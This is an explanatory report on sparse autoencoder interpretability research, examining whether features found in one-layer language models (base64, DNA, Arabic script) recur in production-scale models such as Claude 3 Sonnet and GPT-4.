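# Do the dictionary features of one-layer language models recur in production-scale models?

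## What is a dictionary feature, and what would it mean for one to recur?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks those numbers down into "features", each of which tends to switch on for one recognisable kind of text. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. The two central studies on this subject come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 strings, among many others. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then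 in commercial use.

People often say that the small model's features recur in large ones. Checking this requires knowing what a feature is and what would count as finding the same feature in both models.

### Neurons and superposition

Claude, like nearly every current language model, is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. For each input token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. The MLP turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and converts the result back to the original length. The entries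 of the longer list are called neurons. In the one-layer model, the residual stream has 128 numbers per token and the MLP has 512 neurons. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one place in the model, such as the residual stream or the MLP neurons.

Some neurons stand for one thing, but one of those 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. You can infer almost nothing about the text from knowing that this neuron fired. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and look for another unit because of them.

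One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent far more properties than it has neurons if it tolerates some interference, meaning that when one property is present, the activations also point slightly along the directions of others. If each property is rare, two of them seldom occur together, and the interference does little harm.

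*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example of superposition, in which a single number h stores two properties. Let h be +1 when property A is present, −1 when property B is present, and 0 when neither is. The positive part of h recovers A, and the positive part of −h recovers B. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If A and B each occur independently on one token in a thousand, that happens on one token in a million. The scheme works because the readout discards negative values. A purely linear readout leaves half of the variance of each property unexplained, however rare they are.

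Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Researchers have not fully settled whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in real language models. Bricken and colleagues show that a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss even without superposition. Their example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model must guess among three tokens in the other three contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses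 between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes the hypothesis as its working assumption and tries to recover the directions. It approximates each activation x as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

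Here b is a constant list of numbers, the bias, which is the same for every token. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a list as long as x itself, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token. A second formula gives the strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

ReLU leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The SAE takes a weighted sum of the entries of x − b, using weights wᵢ that belong to feature i, adds an offset cᵢ, and discards the result if it is negative. A feature with strength above zero fires on that token. (Templeton and colleagues skip the subtraction of b, which changes nothing essential, since the offset can absorb it.)

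Training adjusts b and all the dᵢ, wᵢ and cᵢ to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which charges a price λ for every unit of strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. The directions must have length one, or else the SAE could dodge the charge by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match. Templeton and colleagues close the same loophole by multiplying each strength by the length of its direction.

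If a single direction accounts for an amount s of an activation, the SAE gives it the strength f that minimises (s − f)² + λf, which is f = s − λ/2. The penalty λf therefore makes every strength a bit too small, and a direction that contributes less than λ/2 gets a strength of zero. This means that the set of features worth having depends on λ.

The researcher sets λ and chooses where in the model to collect activations, how many features the dictionary will have, and what text to run through the model. Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion MLP activations from the Pile (a public collection of text). They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and focused mostly on one with 4,096. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, because it is smaller than the MLP layer and because they expected abstract features in the middle of the model.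 Their three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 fired on a typical token.

These choices explain why some papers avoid the word "feature" for the units of an SAE. Shi and colleagues say "latent" instead, because they think nobody should assume at the outset that the SAE's units are the ones the model uses. That concern is fair, and in this report "feature" means only a unit of a dictionary, with its direction and strengths.

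### The universality hypothesis

Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. One definition of "feature" that Elhage and colleagues considered, and the one they had in mind when writing, is a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. This nearly makes universality true by definition, and they admitted that it is slightly circular.

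The hypothesis has a weak version, that networks learn similar kinds of features, and a strong version, that they learn the same ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found support for only the weak version in small networks trained to compose the elements of a mathematical group, such as the symmetries of a shape. All of the networks learned variants of one algorithm. But networks with the same architecture could learn different sets of internal representations, and those that learned the same ones could learn them in a different order, so one could not have predicted a network's representations from those of another.

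A more basic difficulty is that two models do not share a coordinate system, so their feature directions cannot be compared directly. If you rotate a model's residual stream and build the reverse rotation into every set of weights that reads from it, the model behaves identically but every feature direction has changed. Elhage and colleagues make this point about any part of a network where the individual coordinates have no special role. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint on small transformers, argues that the universality hypothesis "lacks operational specification" and proposes that two training runs learn the same features if some rotation aligns their directions. This definition is reasonable, but applying it requires finding the rotation. The alternative is to compare features by something that does not depend on the model's internal coordinates, and there are three obvious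 candidates.

### Three tests of recurrence

In one sense, a feature recurs if a feature in another model is given the **same label**. A person chooses the label, such as "base64", after reading the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Base64 represents arbitrary computer data with 64 printable characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, + and /. Every three bytes become four characters, so six spaces in a row become ICAgICAg. Base64 makes a good test case because there is little room for argument about whether a string is base64.

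Most labels are less precise, and people are good at finding patterns. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an earlier language model. Annotators looked at sets of sentences that scored highest along individual coordinates of the model's output and found a pattern in 80% of them. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Labels are also coarse. Three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary fit the label "base64", but they fire on different parts of base64 strings. A shared label is a place to start looking for recurrence, but it is weak evidence by itself.

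A feature can recur in the sense that a feature in another model fires in the same pattern. The activation correlation measures this. It is the Pearson correlation between the two features' strengths on each token when both models are run on the same text. It is 1 when the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Suppose two features are simply on or off, each fires on 100 tokens in a million, and they share 72 of those tokens. The correlation is the share of tokens on which both fire, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

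(0.000072 − 0.0001 × 0.0001) / (0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.72

The plain rate of agreement would barely distinguish these two features from an unrelated pair. They disagree on only 56 tokens in the million, so they agree 99.99% of the time, but two features with nothing in common would agree 99.98% of the time, because both are nearly always off. The correlation effectively ignores the tokens where both are off. For rare on/off features, it is roughly the number of shared tokens divided by the geometric mean of the two totals. It can therefore be well below 1 even when one feature fires only where the other does. If one feature fires on 100 tokens and another fires on just 25 of those, the correlation is 0.5. This matters because larger dictionaries tend to replace broad features with narrow ones. Real features also vary in strength, so the tokens on which they fire most strongly affect the correlation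 most.

Bricken and colleagues computed these correlations over 40,960,000 tokens. They matched each feature with the feature in the other dictionary that had the highest correlation with it. The median correlation of these best matches was 0.72 between two one-layer models. Every feature has a best match, however poor, so only the size of the correlation is evidence that a feature recurs.

The remaining test is whether two features push their models' predictions the same way, since a feature might fire on the right text without the model using it. This is fairly easy to calculate in a one-layer model because almost nothing stands between the MLP and the output. Multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead to the vocabulary scores gives its logit weights, which measure how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. In a deeper model, later layers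 transform the feature first, so the researcher usually has to turn it up or down and see how the predictions change.

The firing test and the effect test can give very different results. Bricken and colleagues found two features, one from each of their models, that fire on the abbreviation of a journal's name in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both features raise the score of the full stop that comes next, and they differ only on the rest of the vocabulary, which was unlikely to appear there anyway. A poor match in logit weights can therefore be mostly noise, so one has to check which tokens produced it.

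All three tests compare individual features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls similarity at this level implementation universality. It distinguishes this from representational universality, the degree to which two networks hold the same information in whatever form. Two models could hold much the same information but have few individual features in common.

### What may differ between the two models

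A claim of recurrence also has to specify how different the two models are. In the least demanding comparison, the models share an architecture and training text and differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models this way and called the result "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

Comparing models of different sizes is a harder test of recurrence, and the result can depend on which model's features are being matched. A large model may well represent everything a small model does and much more. Most of the small model's features would then have a match in the large model, while most of the large model's features would have none in the small one.

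Models of the same size can differ in architecture, for instance in their activation function. They can also differ in training data, which is a good reason to expect that some features won't recur. Bricken and colleagues estimate that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile is an abbreviated PLOS journal name inside a citation. A model trained on other text might have no use for a feature that detects these names. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists earlier findings of similar representations across seeds, widths, architectures and training sets, and even between vision and language models. These findings are encouraging, but most concern whole representations rather than single features.

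All of this changes at once between the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet had also been trained further after its initial training on text, and its SAEs were much larger and took their input from a different part of the network. A feature that recurs despite all those differences is impressive, but when one doesn't recur, it is nearly impossible to tell which difference was responsible.

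Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained SAEs from a different seed, keeping the dictionary size fixed, and counted how many feature directions had a match in the retrained dictionary. The share was 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096, and only 54.5% with 32,768. If similar rates held for other SAEs, nearly half the features in a large dictionary could lack a match even in a second dictionary trained on the same model.

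## Which features did the one-layer study find, and did a second model learn them too?

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers, A and B, on the same 100 billion tokens of the Pile. The models differ only in their random seed. The researchers then trained a series of dictionaries on each model's MLP activations, using different tokens for A and B. The dictionary they studied most, A/1, has 4,096 features for A's 512 neurons, and B/1 is its counterpart for B.

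Of the 4,096 features, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens, so the analyses leave them out. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the dictionary's approximation of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. A dictionary with 131,072 features kept 94.5%. They advise treating these percentages with great caution, because the last few percentage points may require a huge number of rare features.

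### Kinds of features

Many of the features are context features, which fire throughout one kind of text, such as DNA sequences. Many others fire on one token in one context. For example, a feature in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the scores of words like "denominator" and "remainder". One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features for "the" in different settings. Other features are for very specific strings. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", and a chain of others reproduces the phrase "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which presumably appeared in thousands of software licences in the training data.

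Every feature in a one-layer model can also be described by the tokens it makes more likely. A base64 feature raises the scores of tokens such as Qg and zA, which are plausible pieces of base64. If the model then generates one of those tokens, the feature fires again, and the model keeps writing base64.

One of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He looked at examples across the full range of activation strengths, because a feature or neuron can be easy to interpret when it fires strongly and hard to interpret when it fires weakly. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. These scores are one person's judgement of his own team's work, but features also did better in a test with a language model. Claude read a description of each feature or neuron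 and judged which tokens it would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

### Testing a label with a formula

For four features, Bricken and colleagues went further and replaced the reader with a formula, which they call a computational proxy. It estimates how much more likely a string s would be if it came from a particular context than if it came from the Pile at large:

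score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

For DNA, the formula treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼. It estimates P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. If the string consists of the tokens AGT and GCC, and each makes up one token in a million (an invented figure), then P(s) is 10⁻¹², while P(s | DNA) is (¼)⁶, or about 0.00024. The string is about 240 million times more likely under the DNA hypothesis, which gives a score of about 19.

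Earlier tokens can affect how strongly a feature fires on a token, so the proxy tries several starting points for the string and keeps the highest score. For DNA, the string must contain at least two tokens. Otherwise the word CAT would count as DNA wherever it appeared, because (¼)³ is far larger than the share of tokens in the Pile that are CAT. A token counts as DNA if its score is positive.

The DNA feature's strength has a correlation of 0.80 with the proxy's yes-or-no answer. Most of the mismatch seems to come from errors in the proxy. Bricken and colleagues looked at a sample of tokens on which the two disagreed, and in all but two cases the feature was indicating DNA that the proxy had missed. For example, the proxy fails on TGG AGT because of the space. The feature also fires on the punctuation in 5'-TCT, just before the sequence starts. This helps the model predict the DNA letters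 that follow, and switching the feature off makes those predictions worse. However, the feature sometimes starts firing a token or so late.

The Arabic and Hebrew proxies rely on each script having its own blocks of character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. It makes up 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely on and 98% of those on which its strength is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), but another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places.

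To test whether the feature affected the model's predictions, Bricken and colleagues ran the model on Arabic text, subtracted the feature from the activations, and found that predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also held features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched the features' labels.

### The same features in the second model

They then searched B/1 for the best match of each of the four features.

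| Feature in A/1 | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its best match in B/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

All four matches are very good, and each feature agrees better with its counterpart in the other model than with its proxy, the formula meant to define its concept. For base64, A's feature has a correlation of 0.85 with B's but only 0.38 with the proxy. If each model's base64 feature were the proxy plus independent errors, and B's followed the proxy as loosely as A's does, the correlation between the two features would be about 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.14. The two features must therefore depart from the proxy in mostly the same places. One likely reason is that the proxy also fires on hexadecimal strings (which use only the digits and the letters A to F), and A has a separate feature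 for those.

No single neuron in model A closely matches any of these features. The highest correlation between any neuron and the base64 feature is only 0.18, and for the Hebrew feature it is 0.1. The neuron closest to the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

However, Bricken and colleagues say these four features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and that it would be hard to write a proxy for most features, such as a feature for text about fantasy games. Features that are easy to test are probably also easy to match across models. DNA and Hebrew have much sharper boundaries than text about fantasy games and look like almost nothing else in the Pile, so two models' features for them have little room to differ.

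The median best match of 0.72 mentioned earlier is the better guide, and half of the features fall below it. Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor matches. The two dictionaries may have split the same information into features differently, or the two models may have learned different things. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because A/1 and B/1 come from different models and different dictionary training runs.

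*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that, under a strict test of the features' directions, fewer than 4% of features matched between dictionaries trained on the same model with only the seed changed. The unmatched features may matter less, though. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

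Recurrence doesn't guarantee that a feature means anything. Neel Nanda, whom Bricken and colleagues invited to comment, replicated their core results on an open-source one-layer model. More than half of the features in his dictionary fired extremely rarely, and nearly all of those had almost the same encoder direction, which determines when a feature fires. Nanda could not work out what the direction represented, but it appeared again with other random seeds, and he took this as a sign that it was a real property of the model. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar cluster of very rare features in their own dictionaries and suspected that it came from the training of the sparse autoencoder. Both explanations are possible, because a consistent quirk in the training method would also produce the same direction with every seed.

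The two models were also given the same text, which could account for some of the agreement. A control experiment provides some evidence against this. Bricken and colleagues shuffled A's weights and trained a dictionary on the resulting model, and few of its features made sense apart from those for single tokens.

### Do neurons recur as well as features?

Bricken and colleagues ran the same search on the neurons of the two models, and the median best match was 0.46, so features recur better than neurons do. The comparison is uneven, since each feature was matched against up to 4,096 candidates and each neuron against only 512, which gave features more chances of a lucky match. But correlations tend to be higher between units that fire often and in overlapping places, as neurons do, so it isn't obvious whether the comparison favors features or neurons overall.

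Wes Gurnee and colleagues had a way of dealing with this problem. For *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared neurons across five copies of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, each trained from a different seed. They did this for two sizes of the model. They ran 100 million tokens through the copies and found each neuron's best match in each of the other four. They then found its best match among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted that correlation from the real one:

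excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

The random mixtures contain the same information as the neurons, but we have no particular reason to expect them to be meaningful units. If a neuron matches a random mixture as well as it matches another neuron, the match between neurons is not evidence that neurons in particular are meaningful units.

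By this measure very few neurons recur. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, just over 1%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in the small version and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small open model. The authors say there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, and they don't know why the small GPT-2 scores so much higher. They suggest one explanation, that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but they didn't train enough models to check.

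The neurons that recur look a lot like the features in A/1. Most fire rarely, and most have a clear meaning. The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet each have a neuron that fires on the letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to position in the text, grammatical properties such as negation, or topics such as places in Canada or places in Japan. Some promote specific tokens, as some features in A/1 do. One raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.

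Comparing five models also showed that a good match is mostly not a fluke of one pair. For the average neuron, the best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.049 higher than in the least similar one. For the universal neurons, the gap was 0.105. This is mildly reassuring about the one-layer study, which had only one pair of models and so could not check this, although it doesn't show that features behave like neurons in this respect.

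The 1% and the 0.72 aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that features are dozens of times more universal than neurons. The 0.72 is a median correlation with nothing subtracted, while the 1% is the share of neurons that exceed a demanding threshold after a baseline is subtracted. Bricken and colleagues did not compare their features with random mixtures, and Gurnee and colleagues did not train any dictionaries, though they suggested doing so as future work. It's fair to conclude that most neurons don't recur even when the architecture and training text are identical, and that features did noticeably better in the one study that compared the two directly.

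The small minority of universal neurons seems to matter for the models' performance. A follow-up on five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that these neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them are still universal at later stages, and that disabling them makes predictions significantly worse.

Some researchers have recently disputed the view that neurons are poor units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. If that holds up, researchers may have less need for dictionaries when tracing how a single model reaches its answer. But sparsity is a property of a single model, so a sparse set of neurons in one model could still be completely different from the set in another.

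### When features fire alike but seem to act differently

The matches so far are based on when features fire. Bricken and colleagues also compared logit weights to check whether features that fire together have the same effect on the model's predictions. At first the results look bad, because many matched features across the dictionary have similar activations but dissimilar logit weights. The two Arabic features, for example, have an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23.

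Their explanation is interference. A feature has a logit weight for every token in the vocabulary, but in these models its effect has to pass through a residual stream with only 128 dimensions. The vocabulary is far larger than that, so the model can't set all the weights independently. A feature that raises the scores of Arabic tokens also slightly raises or lowers the scores of thousands of unrelated tokens. These side effects depend on how the model's other features are arranged, which differs from seed to seed.

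A made-up example shows how much damage this does to the correlation. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the Arabic features of both models raise the same 500 of them by 3 units. Suppose also that every token's weight includes a random part that is unrelated between the models, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Across the vocabulary, the shared part has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 3², or about 0.09, and the random part has a variance of about 0.30. The correlation is then

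0.09 / (0.09 + 0.30) ≈ 0.23

So the two features could both raise the score of every Arabic token and still have a correlation of 0.23. The plot of the real logit weights is consistent with this. The Arabic tokens cluster in the corner where both models raise the score, and the other tokens form a shapeless cloud in the middle.

The journal-name pair from the previous section is a more extreme case. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features fire on "pone" (short for PLOS ONE), and the full stop is the only token they both promote strongly. If the made-up example had one shared token instead of 500, the expected correlation would be less than 0.001, and noise would determine whether the actual correlation was positive or negative.

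A better test would measure the effect a feature has on real predictions. The most direct way is to switch off every feature on every piece of text and record how the predictions change, but this would take too much computation. Bricken and colleagues used a cheaper approximation, which they call attribution. At each token, they multiply the strength of the feature by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next:

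attribution of feature i at token j = fᵢ(token j) × (logit weight of feature i for token j + 1)

If the journal feature fires with strength 5 on "pone", the next token is a full stop, and the feature's logit weight for the full stop is 2, the attribution is 5 × 2 = 10. The feature may have an odd weight for "banana", but that weight is never used because "banana" never follows "pone". Repeating this for a random sample of tokens gives a list of scores for each feature, and one can then correlate the lists of two features from different models.

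Features with similar activations also had similar attributions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that, in one-layer models, activation correlation is a good proxy for similarity of effect.

I think this is mostly right, but the attribution test is less independent than it sounds.

The attribution is the feature's strength multiplied by a second number, so it is zero wherever the feature is off. Two features that fire on the same tokens therefore have zeros in the same places, and this alone makes their attributions look alike. Stronger and more direct evidence comes from switching off the Arabic feature in each model, which had consistent effects on the predictions.

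### Resemblances to earlier findings

Models A and B differ only in their random seed, so finding the same features in both is an easy test of universality. To make a stronger case, Bricken and colleagues also compared their features with features and neurons that researchers had already reported in other models. Those models differ much more from A and B, but the evidence is weaker. Nobody ran the models on the same text and computed a correlation, so the features were matched only by their labels.

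The closest resemblance is to neurons in an earlier Anthropic study, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which changed a transformer's activation function to make its neurons easier to interpret. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each entry in a list by its softmax share, and the softmax gives most of the total to the largest entries. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This shrinks a property spread over many neurons but largely preserves one on a single neuron, so training favors giving properties their own neurons.

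Earlier work on a one-layer SoLU model found a neuron that fires on base64. It raises the scores of mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words and lowers the scores of common English words. The same model has a neuron for text in capitals. Bricken and colleagues found features for both, as well as one for hexadecimal, which had also appeared as a neuron in the SoLU work. The base64 match impressed them most, because the SoLU model had a different architecture and somewhat different training data. Base64 features appeared so reliably in their own dictionaries that they began using them to check whether a training run had gone wrong.

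The label for the base64 neuron is better supported than most, because the neuron passed tests of both when it fires and what effect it has. Elhage and colleagues describe most of their exploration as superficial and say they are not very confident in most of their interpretations. They later warned that the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly are a poor guide to what it does the rest of the time.

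Some features also resemble ones found in a wider range of models. Smith had trained a dictionary on the residual stream of a six-layer model and found one feature that detects German and several that detect title case. Bricken and colleagues found both kinds, along with a French feature and a feature for prime factors that resemble units from earlier work on neurons. Nanda's replication also has a title-case feature.

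The most distant comparison is with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, in which Goh and colleagues had found neurons for regions of the world. The one-layer dictionaries have features for Australia, Canada, Africa, and Israel and Palestine. When the grammar calls for a place name, these features raise the scores of names from their region. Bricken and colleagues say only that this "vaguely mirrors" the CLIP neurons. That caution seems right, because a feature that predicts the names of Canadian cities and a neuron that responds to images of Canada may have little in common beyond the label "Canada".

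Some of CLIP's best-known neurons had no good counterpart in the one-layer model. CLIP has neurons that detect particular people, including one for Donald Trump. The one-layer model's nearest equivalents only respond to a person's name and predict the next word, or predict the name itself. Bricken and colleagues found nothing clearly analogous to CLIP's emotion neurons. The model may be too small, since 512 neurons and one layer may not be enough to represent an emotion across the many ways a text can express it. But the cause could also be that the model wasn't trained on images, or that the SAE missed an emotion feature, since even the largest dictionary missed part of what the MLP contributes.

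## Do the same features appear in production-scale models?

Larger models have features for emotions and for particular people. It is less clear whether they also have the one-layer model's features for base64 and DNA, because the researchers who trained dictionaries on commercial models were mostly looking for other things. They described some features that resemble the one-layer model's, but in the main studies nobody ran both kinds of model on the same text and correlated their features. The evidence at this scale is therefore that researchers gave similar labels to features in both.

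### Small models with several layers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two somewhat larger but still small open models, Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. Like Bricken and colleagues, they used text from the Pile, but they mostly applied the SAEs to the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons.

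Many of the features they describe concern single tokens. Some fire only on full stops, on newlines or on the word "the". One fires on "if" in computer code, and another on "dis" at the start of words such as "disclosed". Several features fire on apostrophes, each in a different context. One mostly predicts the "s" in words like "let's", and when the researchers removed it from the activations, the score of "s" fell more than that of any other token. Others fire on the apostrophe in "I'll", in "don't" and in names like O'Brien. The one-layer dictionaries similarly have different features for "the" in different contexts.

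Cunningham and colleagues describe no feature for base64, hexadecimal or DNA, but this is weak evidence that the Pythia models lack them, because the researchers found their apostrophe features by running an ordinary English sentence through the model and seeing which features fired. That method won't find a base64 feature.

They also scored features in bulk. GPT-4 read five passages on which a feature fired strongly and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's strength on every token of ten other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Among the first five features in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning the predicted strengths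 tended to be higher where the actual strengths were lower.

On average, the features did better than every alternative set of directions the researchers tried, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. One possible reason is that features in later layers are often best explained by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 saw only the text on which they fired. If so, labels become less reliable in deeper layers, and large models have many more of those layers.

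The dictionaries also missed a good deal of what the models represent. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's approximation raised the model's perplexity on the Pile from 25 (as uncertain as choosing among 25 equally likely tokens) to 40. A model can therefore represent something that its dictionary has no feature for.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, a commercial model, over 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature strengths on each token and sets the others to zero. This avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes and lets the researcher choose directly how many features fire.

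Large dictionaries tend to have many dead features, meaning features that have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without any countermeasures. To prevent this, they set each feature's encoder weights equal to its direction at the start of training, and added a loss term that trains dead features to model the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7% of the features in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

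Templeton and colleagues had no such remedy for dead features in their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the 1-million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one, and 65% in the 34-million one, which left the largest with only about 12 million working features. All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

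These dictionaries are less complete than they can appear. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with a dictionary's approximation, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the loss to the loss with the activations set to zero. Setting GPT-4's residual stream to zero does so much damage that almost any approximation scores well on this measure. Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's design. With the number of active features fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

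The studies also took activations from different parts of their models. Bricken and colleagues used the MLP neurons of a model whose MLP feeds straight into the output. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. Gao and colleagues used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted a layer near the end that wasn't yet specialised for predicting the next token.

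The Sonnet dictionaries are hard to compare fairly with the one-layer dictionaries because they were trained on the residual stream in the middle of the model. The residual stream at that point is the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary trained on it can include features computed by an earlier MLP but not features computed only by later layers. A feature might therefore be missing from the Sonnet dictionaries only because a later layer computes it.

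Training dictionaries on the MLP layers of bigger models, as with one-layer models, was hard at first. Cunningham and colleagues found many features that were easier to interpret than neurons, but in some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features fired often enough to interpret.

### Looking for base64 and DNA

Templeton and colleagues describe no Sonnet features for base64, hexadecimal or DNA. Their dictionaries may well contain such features, since they have millions of live features and the researchers described only a tiny fraction, many of them chosen for their interest or their relevance to safety. But the study doesn't report a base64 feature, so it can't be cited as showing that the base64 feature recurs.

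Some of Sonnet's features respond to the format of text. One group fires on syntax elements in code and, displayed together, looks like syntax highlighting in a code editor. Others fire on a particular position in a list, regardless of the items. One Los Angeles feature fires strongly on phone numbers with the city's area codes and on UCLA web addresses. The researchers looked at where these features fired and named the pattern, so the features passed only the label test.

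The closest thing to a named pair is Canada. The one-layer dictionaries and Sonnet's 34-million-feature dictionary each have a Canada feature. The one-layer feature predicts Canadian place names, while many of Sonnet's country features fire on the country's name and on passages that describe it. Nobody has reported how strongly the two Canada features correlate.

Templeton and colleagues make one general comparison, describing Sonnet's simpler features, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure, as "in some ways similar" to the one-layer model's features. The comparison deserves some weight because experienced researchers made it, but they report no measurement of the similarity.

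*Scaling Monosemanticity* could have measured how closely its features' activations correlate with those of the one-layer model's features, because it made a very similar comparison between features and neurons. For a random subset of features in the 1-million dictionary, it computed the activation correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The one-layer study had a similar result, so features rarely coincide with neurons in either model. This would be true even if the two models had no features in common.

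Outsiders can't fill the gap for Sonnet or GPT-4, because recording the models' activations requires access to their internals. OpenAI published a viewer in which anyone can look for a GPT-4 feature with a given label, but it released the SAEs only for open models.

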